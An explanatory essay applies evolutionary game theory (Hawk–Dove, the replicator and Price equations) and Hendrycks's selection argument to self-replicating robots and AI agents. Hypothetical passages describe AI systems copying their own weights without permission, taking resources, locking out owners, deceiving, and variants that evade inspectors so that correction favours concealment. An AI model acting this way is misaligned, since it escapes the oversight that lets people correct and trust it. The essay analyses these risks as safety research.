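# Would machines built to be gentle evolve toward aggression if they could reproduce?

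## What selection needs, and what it means for a machine to reproduce

Natural selection is the process by which types that leave more copies of themselves come to make up more of a population. Biologists described it for living things, but it may also act on machines, if they reproduce. Imagine a thousand identical robots on a plain with plenty of sunlight and scrap metal. Their builders made them gentle. Each gathers its own power and parts, builds a copy when it has enough, and leaves its neighbours alone even when taking from them would help it reproduce faster. Then one copy comes out slightly different and takes power and parts from the machines beside it. It finishes its own copies sooner, and those copies do the same. If the altered type leaves three copies for every two that an ordinary machine leaves, its descendants outnumber all the others after eighteen rounds of copying.

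That calculation assumes that taking gives the same advantage at every stage. It probably doesn't, because a machine surrounded by others that also take will find less to take. Still, the population in the story ends up mostly aggressive even though nobody set out to build an aggressive machine. The same worry applies to AI software, which is far easier to copy than a robot.

### Three conditions

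*The Units of Selection* (1970), by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, gives the standard account of what such a change requires. Individuals must differ (variation), some kinds must survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential reproduction), and offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three conditions hold, the population evolves. Before the odd copy appeared, the thousand robots reproduced and their copies resembled them, but the robots were all identical, so there was nothing to select.

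Godfrey-Smith pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that offspring must inherit the trait, but not necessarily the reproductive success that came with it. If tall individuals have more children and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproduction by then. A robot that a sandstorm happens to miss will leave more copies than its buried neighbours, but the copies won't inherit its luck. They will inherit a routine for draining other machines' batteries if it is stored in the control software.

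None of this requires genes. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. One of his examples is a test-tube experiment by Spiegelman and his colleagues, who mixed RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, a resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. Whether the difference between the two molecules affected their reproduction depended on the environment, and the same should be true of differences between machines.

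The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this independence from material "substrate neutrality". The idea has critics. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* (Schoenmakers, Reydon and Kirschning, 2024) reviews attempts to extend the theory beyond biology. One objection it reports to evolutionary accounts of business is that similar firms are not a population in the biologist's sense, because a biological population is defined by reproduction and common descent, not mere likeness. AI software mostly meets this objection, since a copied file has a parent and a traceable lineage. The objection has more force where a company imitates what a rival's product does without copying any of it.

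The variation can also be deliberate. Godfrey-Smith's conditions do not require it to be random, so an engineer's edit counts just as a copying error does.

### Butler and von Neumann

The idea that machines might evolve is nearly as old as *On the Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. He thought the breeding of machines would "remain always in our hands", though he allowed that they might one day develop reproductive organs he could hardly picture. He expected future machines to be free of avarice and to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need people to feed and repair them. He then called for the immediate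 destruction of every machine. The letter is partly a joke, but its argument for kindness is serious. Because that argument rests entirely on machines' dependence on people, it gives no reason to expect kindness from machines that can feed and repair themselves.

Butler could not say how a machine would make another of its own kind, but the mathematician John von Neumann worked it out in lectures of 1949 and a manuscript of 1952–53, published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). One unit, A, builds whatever machine a coded description specifies, using parts from a surrounding supply. Another, B, copies descriptions. A controller, C, has B make two copies of the description, has A build a machine from one, attaches the other to the new machine and releases both. If the machine is given a description of A + B + C, it produces a second A + B + C with the same description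 attached, ready to repeat the process. Von Neumann then added D, which stands for any additional equipment.

The description allows the machine to evolve. A random change to the working parts of A, B or C will usually stop the machine from reproducing properly, and a change to the passage of the description that specifies A, B or C yields sterile offspring. But a change to the passage that specifies D yields offspring that have different equipment, reproduce as well as before, and pass the change on to their own offspring. Gentleness in such a machine would most naturally be part of D, so a lineage could lose it without losing the ability to reproduce.

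Von Neumann cared more about heritable mutation than about copying alone. Crystals also make more of themselves, so he proposed to exclude them by requiring that a self-reproducing thing be able to pass on mutations. He also noticed that his machines would collide as they spread into the same space, and that these conflicts might drive their evolution. He wrote that the conditions for this might be complicated but "deserve study", though he did not pursue the matter further.

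### What an AI system can pass on

AI systems can reproduce in several ways, which differ in what the copy inherits and in who decides to make it. The simplest is to copy a model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds. The copy inherits all of them exactly. The company that holds the weights decides whether to copy them, but if a developer has published them, anyone who downloads them can decide. A system with access to its own weights and to a computer that could run them might, in principle, make the copy without asking anyone. If a million exact copies of one model are running, selection can favour that model over other models without favouring any of the copies over the rest, because they are all the same type.

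Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new examples, makes a descendant differ from its parent. The descendant keeps most of its parent's traits and adds whatever it learns from the new examples, intended or not. Developers and their customers choose which models to fine-tune. When weights are published, strangers can make that choice too, and can fine-tune one another's results.

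A system prompt is a set of instructions that an operator gives a model before a conversation begins; an agent template adds tools, permissions and routines. People copy these from each other, edit them and drop the ones that work poorly. The text is passed on even if the model changes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines companies that give their agents rules such as "don't break the law", and a less scrupulous company that changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Such an edit takes only a moment, and every later copy of the template inherits it. When an agent is allowed to launch other agents and write their instructions, software can make the decision to copy.

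A successor model that its predecessor helped to build is a looser case of reproduction. The older model may write the training code, compose the training examples or grade the newer model's answers. Even without sharing weights, it might pass on habits through those examples and grades, including habits that nobody meant to pass on. In principle that is enough for heredity, which in Godfrey-Smith's account requires only that parent and offspring resemble each other more than individuals picked at random from the two generations do. The developer still decides whether to train the successor, but Hendrycks expects human influence to shrink as AI systems take over AI development.

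A robot that builds robots comes closest to von Neumann's scheme. Its offspring inherit its design files and control software, but not its dents or worn bearings. As long as the robot depends on people for parts and power, those people decide how many copies there will be. If it can gather its own parts and power, as the robots on the plain can, it can reproduce without any human decision.

In animals, most of what a parent learns never reaches its genes. Software has no such barrier, so an agent that learns a useful trick can write it into the template for its copies. Von Neumann saw that an automaton could rewrite its own hereditary description based on experience. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, makes a similar claim about AI that evolves, which could inherit acquired traits and improve by design without waiting for useful mutations. This is a reason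 to expect fast change, but it doesn't determine whether the machines would become more or less aggressive.

The direction of evolution depends a good deal on whether people decide which systems to copy. If they do, they act as breeders, and the process is called breeder selection; otherwise, selection is uncontrolled. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw the same distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Real deployments may be hard to classify this way, and in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators will struggle to use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

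The geneticist Walter Bodmer argues in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human intervention and keep getting better at it. He may be right about machines displacing people, but evolution itself requires less. Dairy cattle evolve even though farmers arrange nearly every birth, and Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretically important divide within biology between natural and artificial selection. Lewontin's conditions can hold in both. However, the behavior that leads to more copies is pleasing a breeder under artificial selection, while under natural selection it may be getting hold of electricity.

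### Aggression, selfishness and the taking of resources

The warning that machines would evolve to be aggressive can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often poor evidence for the others. The altered robot on the plain is aggressive toward other machines in the sense that it takes resources in ways that harm them, regardless of what it feels.

Aggression toward people is separate from aggression toward other machines. A robot that drains its neighbours' batteries might never harm a human, and its owners might be pleased with it. If a trading program ruins rival programs, its owner would consider it a good product and want to copy it. A program that locks its owner out of the accounts will probably leave few descendants as long as people do the copying, but that check disappears if they don't. Machines could also cooperate closely with their own copies and treat people as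 obstacles, in which case peace among the machines would not protect people.

Selfishness is broader than aggression. It includes anything a machine does that helps it spread but leaves others worse off, whatever the motive, and much of it involves no force. If an assistant flatters its users when it should correct them, and they recommend it as a result, it spreads and leaves them worse off. Hendrycks is mainly concerned with this kind of selfishness, in which machines deceive, seek power, and have weak moral constraints and little regard for humans. An experiment that tests whether robots fight bears on his argument only indirectly.

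Machines can also acquire resources without hostility. Lewontin describes two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. The strain that divides faster makes up a growing share of the population, though neither deprives the other of anything. A robot that covers empty ground with solar panels is in the same position. Any trouble comes later, when the empty ground runs out and further growth deprives others of land.

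All of this conduct can evolve without a machine wanting anything. Mitochondria, the bodies that supply a cell with energy, have their own DNA and replicate inside the cell. Lewontin reports that in the bread mould *Neurospora*, when normal mitochondria share a cell with those of a mutant strain called poky, the mutants take over, apparently by suppressing the replication of the normal ones. This is aggression by the definition above, even though mitochondria have no motives. He also describes a mutant of another fungus, *Aspergillus*, in which the mutant particle also becomes more common inside the cell, but cells that contain only the mutant die. Selection among particles therefore favours the aggressor, but selection among whole organisms works against it.

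Philosophers of biology distinguish the replicator, which gets copied, from the interactor, which deals with the world and on which selection acts directly (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Units and Levels of Selection*). For an AI agent, the replicator might be a file and the interactor the running system. The system's values, if it has any, can affect the number of copies only through what the system does. So a machine with kind motives that habitually crowded out its neighbours would spread just as a ruthless machine with the same habit would. By the same reasoning, selection would work against gentle conduct only if that conduct reduced the number of copies.

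The main positions differ on whether gentle machines would leave fewer copies. Hendrycks holds that competition among companies and among states already selects AI systems and favours selfish ones. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry most about AI reproducing with heritable variation outside human control, though they add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding under human control can also go wrong. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer that AI is domesticated, because people choose to copy the systems that serve them. A fourth position treats this as an engineering problem, since designers could let machines copy themselves but block heritable variation, so that altered copies never have descendants.

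## When a gentle population can be invaded: the mathematics

The altered robot on the plain loses some of its advantage as its descendants multiply, because they meet each other more often and neither gives way. Evolutionary game theory covers cases like this, where how many copies a type leaves depends on which other types are around and how common they are.

The best-known model of such an invasion came out of a puzzle about animals. In many snake species, the males wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together, but hold back when an opponent turns and exposes its side. Biologists used to explain this restraint by saying that unrestrained fighting would harm the species, but an animal that breaks the rules can leave more offspring even while its species suffers. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) found that restraint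 can also benefit the individual, though this depends on the animals' readiness to hit back.

### Hawks and doves

Maynard Smith and Parker set out a simpler version with only two types in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976). Two individuals meet over something both could use. A hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A dove displays, but retreats if its opponent fights. A winner can expect to leave V more copies of itself than a loser, and an injury reduces the expected number of copies by C.

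When two doves meet, each has an even chance of winning and nobody gets hurt, so each can expect V/2. A hawk takes the whole of V from a dove, which gets nothing. When two hawks meet, one wins and the other suffers the injury, so each can expect (V − C)/2. Suppose machines contest a bank of batteries, with V = 2 and C = 4:

| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 |
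| a dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

In a population of doves every machine earns 1 per contest. The first hawk meets only doves and earns 2, so its type spreads. To see how far, let p be the share of hawks and assume that machines meet at random. A hawk then averages p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V, and a dove averages (1 − p)V/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives the hawk's advantage:

advantage of hawks = (V − Cp)/2

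With V = 2 and C = 4, the hawks' advantage over doves is 1 − 2p, where p is the share of hawks. The advantage is largest when hawks are rare and disappears when they make up half the population. Above one half, hawks meet each other so often that doves do better. The share of hawks therefore settles at V/C, here 1/2.

At that point both types earn 0.5, half of what every machine earned before the first hawk appeared. The average payoff for any mix is (V − Cp²)/2. Every contest still has a winner, so the machines collect as many batteries as before, and the whole loss comes from injuries. Hawks spread despite this loss because, until then, they earned more than doves at every stage.

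A larger loss from injury, C, keeps hawks rarer. If C were 20, they would stop at 10% of the population and the average payoff would fall only to 0.9. If V exceeds C, the hawks' advantage stays positive however common they become, and they replace the doves entirely. This may matter for machines, because they can lose less than animals do. An animal that dies loses everything, but a robot whose software is backed up loses only its body, and a program that restarts in a second loses almost nothing. Easy repair, though it sounds like a safety feature, lowers C in this model and so favours hawks.

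Contests can be wasteful even when nobody can get hurt. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, analysed such contests, in which the prize goes to whoever holds out longer. No fixed limit on waiting is stable, because a variant that waits slightly longer would win every time. In the stable outcome, contestants vary at random in how long they hold out. The chance that one is still waiting falls off as e^(−x/V), where x is what it has lost by waiting so far and V is the value of the prize. Their average gain is zero, because together they lose as much by waiting, on average, as the prize is worth. Two programs that tie up processors while each waits for the other to release a file could also gain nothing on average.

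### How fast hawks spread

The payoffs show where hawks stop. To find out how long they take, one needs a rule that turns payoffs into growth. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied what became the standard rule, the replicator equation. They assumed that each type breeds true and that its payoff is its growth rate, so a type with payoff W adds W new individuals per member per unit of time. The population as a whole then grows at the average payoff, and a type's share rises or falls according to the gap between its own payoff and that average:

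dp/dt = p × (payoff of hawks − average payoff)

The average includes the hawks themselves, so this gap equals (1 − p) times the advantage of hawks over doves. Putting in the advantage from above gives the equation for the Hawk–Dove game:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(V − Cp)/2

With V = 2 and C = 4, the right-hand side is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), and solving the equation exactly shows that ln[p(1 − p)/(1 − 2p)²] rises by 1 per unit of time. This quantity is about −13.8 when hawks are one in a million and about −0.3 when they are 25% of the population, so hawks take about 13.5 time units to grow from the first level to the second. They make up less than 1% of the population for the first 9.2 units, so anyone who checks a small sample of machines will probably see nothing wrong until most of that time has passed.

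One unit of time here is how long a population of doves would take to grow about 2.7-fold without limits. If space or power limits the total population and removes hawks and doves at the same rate, their shares change in the same way, because those changes depend only on the difference between the two payoffs.

Contests over batteries might have only a small effect on how many copies a machine makes. If all the payoffs are multiplied by a small number s, hawks take 1/s times as long to spread. With s = 0.01, they need about 1,350 time units to reach 25%. They still stop at one half, since weak selection changes only the speed. For a robot that takes a year to build another, 1,350 units would be more than a thousand years, but for software with a time unit of one minute it is less than a day.

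The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out that the equation cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses. If p starts at zero, it stays there, however large the hawks' advantage. Preventing the first altered copy would therefore protect a gentle population completely, and some designers hope to do that by making copying exact.

The equation also treats the population as infinitely large. For finite populations, biologists often use the Moran process. At each step, one individual, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, makes a copy that replaces an individual chosen at random. In this model, a single machine with a lasting 10% fitness advantage in a large population has only about a 9% chance of taking over, because its line usually dies out by bad luck while it is still small. But if such machines appear 25 separate times, the chance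 that at least one line takes over is about 90%.

### What makes a strategy stable

Maynard Smith and Price introduced the term evolutionarily stable strategy for one that, once most of a population has adopted it, no rare alternative can beat. To make this exact, write π(S, T) for the payoff to a player of S against a player of T. The strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, one of two things holds:

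- π(S, S) > π(T, S), so that a rare T does worse than the S players around it; or
- π(S, S) = π(T, S) and π(S, T) > π(T, T), so that T does equally well while rare, but falls behind once T players start to meet each other.

With V = 2 and C = 4, being a dove fails the test because a hawk among doves earns 2 while the doves earn 1. Being a hawk also fails because a dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks earn −1. A machine that fights in a random half of its contests passes. In a population of such machines, every alternative also earns 0.5, so the second condition applies. Against an alternative that fights with probability m, the half-and-half machine earns 2(1/2 − m)² more than the alternative earns against itself. This difference is positive unless m is also 1/2.

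A population can settle at "half hawks" in two ways. Half of the machines might always fight, or all of them might fight half the time. The amount of fighting is the same in both, but an inspector could remove the aggressive machines and keep the gentle ones only in the first, because in the second every machine is equally aggressive.

Maynard Smith and Parker stress that stability is relative to a list of alternatives, so a proof that a design resists hawks doesn't cover strategies left off the list. Stability also depends somewhat on how reproduction works. Taylor and Jonker proved that, apart from borderline cases, a population near an evolutionarily stable mix returns to it when reproduction is continuous. They also built a three-strategy game in which a population with separate generations doesn't return to the mix, because each generation overshoots it.

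### Meeting one's own kind

Hawks invade because a rare hawk meets only doves. If hawks tended to meet other hawks even while rare, fights would harm them from the start. Biologists call this tendency of like to meet like assortment, and it arises easily when offspring stay near their parents.

Suppose a rare hawk meets another hawk with probability r and a dove the rest of the time. Bergstrom (2000), in *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, gives the payoff in such cases as r·π(x, x) + (1 − r)·π(x, y), where x is the rare strategy and y the common one. For a hawk among doves this comes to r(V − C)/2 + (1 − r)V. The doves around it earn V/2. The hawk does worse than they do if

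r > V/(V + C)

With V = 2 and C = 4, the threshold is 1/3. In the family games that Bergstrom studies, r is the degree of relationship, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half siblings. At these payoffs, a litter of full siblings could keep hawks out, but a litter of half siblings could not. Assortment below the threshold still limits how far hawks spread. At r = 0.2 they level off at 25% of the population, compared with 50% when there is no assortment.

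A better-known approach gives the wrong answer here. The biologist William Hamilton proposed that evolution makes animals behave as if they valued a relative's success at r times their own. For full siblings, a hawk facing a dove then scores 2 and a dove facing a dove scores 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, so the rule predicts that hawks will invade. Alan Grafen first noticed this problem in the Hawk–Dove game, and Bergstrom traces it to fights whose cost depends on what both sides do. A hawk's sibling is often a hawk as well, and Hamilton's sum leaves out the fights between them. With those fights included, a hawk with r = 1/2 earns only 0.5 and fails to invade.

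Whether machines would assort this strongly depends on where their copies go. Robots that build their offspring beside them would have close kin for neighbours. Software that copies itself to any free server would interact with unrelated programs, and r would be near zero. Interacting only with neighbours doesn't always preserve cooperation, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations by Nowak and May in which players on a grid play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which exploiting the other player gives the highest payoff whatever the other does. When the payoff was 2.8 for exploiting a cooperator and 1.1 for mutual cooperation, exploiters filled the grid within six generations. When the payoff for exploitation was only 1.2, cooperators survived alongside them. At intermediate payoffs, cooperators and exploiters kept displacing each other, and the population never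 settled.

### Penalties and retaliation

A penalty can do the same work as assortment. If a hawk that attacks loses F with probability q, a rare hawk earns V − qF on average, against the V/2 of the doves. Hawks fail to invade if

qF > V/2

With V = 2, the expected penalty must exceed 1. An enforcer who catches every attack needs a penalty only slightly larger than what a dove normally earns from a contest, while one who catches 5% of attacks needs a penalty of more than 20. F is limited, because even deleting a machine only prevents the copies it would still have made. If that limit is low, harsher punishment can't make up for poor detection. A penalty half as large as necessary halves the share of hawks, from 50% to 25%.

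Maynard Smith and Price argued that purely symbolic restraint, with no force or other sanction behind it, would not be stable, because nothing would reduce the success of mutants that ignored the symbols. In their model, the contestants themselves impose the sanction.

That model was a computer simulation. Each contest was a series of moves, and at each move an animal could use a conventional tactic such as wrestling, use a dangerous one such as biting, or retreat. A dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Winning scored 60, a serious injury −100 and a scratch −2, with up to 20 more for an uninjured animal if the contest ended quickly. Maynard Smith and Price ran 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies:

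- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and flees from them, much as a dove does.
- Hawk always uses dangerous tactics.
- Bully attacks, but flees if its opponent keeps fighting back.
- Retaliator fights conventionally unless its opponent attacks, and then strikes back.
- Prober-Retaliator behaves like Retaliator, except that it occasionally tries an attack and presses on if it meets no resistance.

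A hawk averaged 80 points against mice, which averaged 29 against each other. Retaliators also averaged 29 against each other, but a hawk averaged −18.1 against them. Retaliators rarely fight each other because none of them attacks first.

A mouse among retaliators averages 29, the same as a retaliator. Without attackers, the ability to strike back makes no difference, so selection does not preserve it and the number of mice can drift upwards by chance. Retaliator therefore fails the strict definition of stability, although Maynard Smith and Price called it stable and noted the tie. Under their payoffs, Prober-Retaliator does better than Retaliator once mice exceed 7%, a bully can invade a mixture of mice and retaliators once mice exceed about 25%, and a hawk can once they exceed about 48%.

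In the two-type game, retaliators that fight hawks on equal terms keep them out as long as the retaliators' share of the population is above V/(V + C), or one third in the example. This is the same threshold as for assortment, because a rare hawk does worse than the rest of the population if more than a third of its contests turn into real fights, whether against its own kin or retaliators. A population designed to be gentle could therefore include many machines that never fight, provided that enough others fight back. If the ability to retaliate takes resources to maintain, as armour or monitoring software would, selection will remove it when hawks are absent, even without drift.

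Maynard Smith and Parker report Gale and Eaves's finding that the five strategies have a second stable outcome, a mixture of hawks and bullies. On the 1973 payoffs, this mixture would be about 58% hawks and would score about 20 on average, compared with 29 for a population of retaliators. Which outcome a species reaches depends on how its ancestors behaved, and designers choose how the first machines behave. Hawks and bullies do best when the starting population never fights back.

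Retaliation also requires the victim to survive the first blow. Maynard Smith and Price noted that if a single dangerous move caused serious injury 90% of the time, striking first would be advantageous and Hawk would become stable. They thought species with such dangerous attacks were probably rare. An attack on software might well be this dangerous if one successful intrusion disables the target before it can respond.

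Respect for ownership avoids some of these problems. Suppose each machine fights for whatever it found first and gives way when it comes second. These machines never fight each other, and each earns 1 on average because it wins half its contests. A hawk in this population gets 2 against newcomers, who yield, but averages −1 against owners, who fight back, so it earns 0.5 overall. A dove also earns 0.5, because it gets nothing from owners and an average of only 1 from newcomers. Both do strictly worse than the machines that respect ownership, so doves can't drift in as they do among retaliators. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that such a rule is stable whenever C exceeds V, even if being first gives no advantage in a fight. The opposite rule, under which owners always yield, is stable too. Under either rule, the machines avoid fighting only if they agree about who was there first.

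### Selection against correction

Designers might accept that aggressive machines will keep appearing, and plan to find and reset them. Whether they can keep up is a question for the Price equation, which George Price, Maynard Smith's co-author, derived to describe any evolutionary change:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is the value of a trait in an individual, w is the number of copies the individual leaves, and Δz is the difference in z between the copies and their parent. A bar marks the population average. The first term is selection, which raises the average if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers any change in the trait between parent and copy, including correction.

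Let z be 1 for an aggressive machine and 0 for a gentle one, so that the average of z is the share p of aggressive machines. Say that aggressive machines leave 1 + s copies for each copy a gentle one leaves, and that designers reset a fraction c of the aggressive copies to gentle in every generation. Selection then contributes sp(1 − p)/w̄ and correction contributes −cp(1 + s)/w̄. The two cancel when

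c = s(1 − p)/(1 + s)

If aggressive machines leave 10% more copies than gentle ones, designers must reset about 9% of the aggressive copies to gentle in each generation to stop aggression from spreading while it is rare. Ten aggressive machines among many thousands would leave eleven copies, and resetting one brings the number back to ten. When half the population is aggressive, the required rate falls to about 4.5%. Of 1,000 machines, the 500 gentle ones leave 500 copies and the 500 aggressive ones leave 550, so resetting 25 aggressive copies leaves 525 of each kind.

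Waiting would take more work, despite the lower rate. Designers would have to find 25 aggressive copies per generation instead of one, just to hold aggression at half the population. Steadily resetting more than 9.1% of aggressive copies each generation eventually eliminates the type from any starting point. A steady 5%, though more than half that rate, lets aggression climb to 45% of the population and stay there. The required rate also rises with the aggressive type's advantage. The aggressive robots on the plain left three copies for every two left by gentle ones, so designers would have to reset a third of the altered copies.

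Gentle machines may also keep producing aggressive ones. If one in 10,000 copies of gentle machines is aggressive and designers reset 20% of aggressive copies, the aggressive share settles at roughly 0.08%, so correction at that rate keeps aggression rare but doesn't eliminate it.

These figures assume that every aggressive copy is equally easy to find. In practice some will be harder to detect than others, and if that difference is heritable, correction will select for the copies that are harder to detect. A variant that inspectors catch only 2% of the time would grow by nearly 8% per generation while rare (1.1 × 0.98 = 1.078). As the more obvious cases disappeared, the reported number of aggressive machines could fall while the true number rose.

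### What the model leaves out

The machines in the Hawk–Dove game cannot learn, but adding a simple kind of learning changes little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Schlag that the population follows the replicator equation if each player looks at another player at random and copies a more successful one with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Hawkish behaviour can therefore spread through a fixed set of machines that never reproduce. More capable learners, which know every available strategy and what it would earn, could also adopt a strategy that nobody is using, which the replicator equation rules out. A population of doves could then produce its first hawk without a mutant.

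Learners can also remember past fights with the same opponent, which Maynard Smith listed among the most important complications he had ignored. *Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (Johnstone, 2001) extended the game to bystanders who watch others fight and adjust how they treat the contestants. Being watched could reduce or increase aggression. Bystanders can escape injury by avoiding a known hawk, but a reputation for winning then becomes valuable in itself, which raises V.

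Foresight might help more. At the balance point every machine earns 0.5, but all of them could earn 1 by never fighting, and machines able to see this might agree to stop. Maynard Smith remarked that rational beings in a waiting contest would toss a coin. But foresight could also help a group coordinate against everyone else. Taylor and Jonker found populations that are stable when individuals keep their own gains but vulnerable to a group of deviants who share theirs. Foresight also makes it useful to commit to fighting. The best reply to a hawk is to retreat at once, so a machine can benefit from being visibly and reliably reckless. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that bull elephants benefit in this way from musth, a periodic frenzy marked by a facial secretion that other elephants can't fake. A machine that could prove what its own code would do might make such a threat even more convincing.

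The basic game also gives all contestants equal strength. Maynard Smith and Parker found that when the two sides differ and both know it, the weaker will usually retreat without a fight, and that real fights occur when information is poor. Inequality weakens retaliation in particular. If a hawk loses a fraction i of its fights with retaliators, it averages (1 − i)V − iC, and retaliation deters it only if i exceeds V/[2(V + C)]. With V = 2 and C = 4, retaliators must win more than one fight in six.

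Finally, the game includes only machines, and its payoffs are measured in copies. Harm to people, animals or land, however great, doesn't change the replicator equation unless someone responds by reducing the offending machines' copies. People can act as the enforcers by deleting offenders or refusing to copy them, but selection then works against the harm only if the expected penalty qF exceeds what the machines gain from it.

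## Competition between developers as natural selection

Owners can keep a population of machines gentle as long as they are willing to stop copying the aggressive ones. Hendrycks doubts that they will stay willing, because they are also competing with each other. A company that copies its gentlest agents may lose business to one that copies its most profitable agents. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if many developers try hard to build good ones.

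Hendrycks's first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise decide which systems spread. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He doesn't assume a malicious developer or a machine that wants power. He contrasts his argument with older accounts of AI risk, in which a single system in one laboratory pursues a badly chosen goal to the extreme. He thinks a machine obsessed with making paperclips would do poorly among rivals without that obsession.

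He also describes a case where the argument fails. A fictional laboratory called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI, has trustworthy staff, and sells its product so cheaply that nobody bothers to develop another. With only one developer and one design, there are no competing products to select from. The argument therefore requires several developers with different products, as the industry has now.

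### How a market meets Lewontin's conditions

Hendrycks expects AI models to vary because customers want different things. An army, a bank and a person who needs help with email will each adapt a general model to their own purposes. Variety also has technical advantages, since a group of different models usually makes fewer errors than any one of them, and a flaw in one is less likely to make the rest fail.

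Retention, his word for heredity, requires only that each generation of systems resemble the one before. Developers customise old models, train new ones on data that older ones produced, and reuse architectures and training environments even when they start from scratch. He also counts imitation, and one of his examples is Microsoft's Edge browser, which is built on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

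Systems differ in fitness because some products sell better than others. A system spreads if it is useful, but also if it only appears useful or would be a nuisance to remove. A company is more likely to switch off an agent that is easy to switch off than one tied into its daily operations.

These conditions are easy to meet, which Hendrycks considers a strength because it leaves only the intensity of selection in doubt. But his first premise is mostly about intensity. Any resemblance between generations satisfies the retention condition, while the speed of change depends on how strong the resemblance is. Animal breeders calculate the change in a trait by multiplying the selected parents' lead over the average by the fraction of it their offspring inherit. If a company that imitates a rival's agent reproduces only a tenth of what made it different, each round of imitation moves the market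 a tenth as far as exact copying would.

Hendrycks says selection will be intense if systems adapt quickly, if there are many kinds, and if companies or countries compete hard. He cites history as evidence that competition has already made AI less safe. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing millions of games, was stronger and more versatile but much harder to understand. Language models then picked up abilities that their developers had neither intended nor predicted. This history suggests that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence for the second premise, because a program can be opaque without being selfish. It mainly shows that selfishness would be harder to see if it evolved.

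### "Don't get caught"

Hendrycks claims that an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" will generally outcompete one told "never break the law", because it has the additional option of breaking the law when that is more advantageous. This is the step in his argument that matters most for machines built to be gentle.

A small model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a strict agent earns 1 per job and companies copy agents in proportion to their earnings. In one job out of twenty, breaking the law would bring in an extra 0.4. A flexible agent takes that chance when it expects to come out ahead. If an offence has probability q of being discovered and discovery costs L in fines and lost business, the flexible agent's average advantage is

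(0.4 − qL)/20

as long as this is positive, and zero otherwise, because it then obeys the law like the strict one. If nobody ever detects the offences, the advantage is 2%.

If nine out of ten developers sell only strict agents, flexible agents start at 10% of the population. With a 2% advantage, they reach 90% after about 222 rounds of copying, or a little over four years if companies choose which agents to copy once a week. The nine careful developers did nothing wrong, and their agents are as law-abiding as they were at the start, but those agents now make up only 10% of the population. This is why Hendrycks says that making some AIs safe doesn't make the population safe.

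The same formula shows when the argument fails. If the authorities catch one offence in ten, a loss of more than 4 per discovery removes the flexible agent's advantage. The agent also has to judge the risk of discovery correctly. If it estimates the risk at 5% when it is really 20%, and L is 4, it commits offences that lose money and falls 2% behind the strict agent. Better judgement would remove this handicap, as would better concealment, which lowers q. The weaker rule therefore probably becomes more valuable as agents become more capable.

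Having more options can also be a disadvantage when other people know about them. A client might pay extra for an agent that cannot cheat, just as people prefer a bank whose clerks cannot empty their accounts. If that trust raised earnings by 3%, strict agents would outgrow flexible ones with a 2% advantage. But this requires clients to be able to tell the two apart, because a flexible agent that can pass for a strict one collects the premium too.

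### What buyers want, and what contracts can do

Hendrycks made his case without a model of this kind. The economist Tyler Cowen objected to that in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He noted that evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, and argued that Hendrycks needed more than verbal argument to support putting the probability of doom above 80%. He wanted any model to account for people copying and recommending the AIs that please them, at least early on, and for people's ability to write contracts that give an AI reasons to do what they want.

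Hendrycks's own examples give some support to Cowen's point about pleasing people. When web browsers competed for users, one feature that spread was the pop-up blocker, which users wanted and advertisers did not. In the model above, customers who drop an agent after a scandal raise L. But customers respond only to what they find out, and they may not mind an offence that benefits them at someone else's expense. A buyer will get rid of an agent that steals from him, but his wish to be pleased might lead him to order more copies of one that steals from his competitors.

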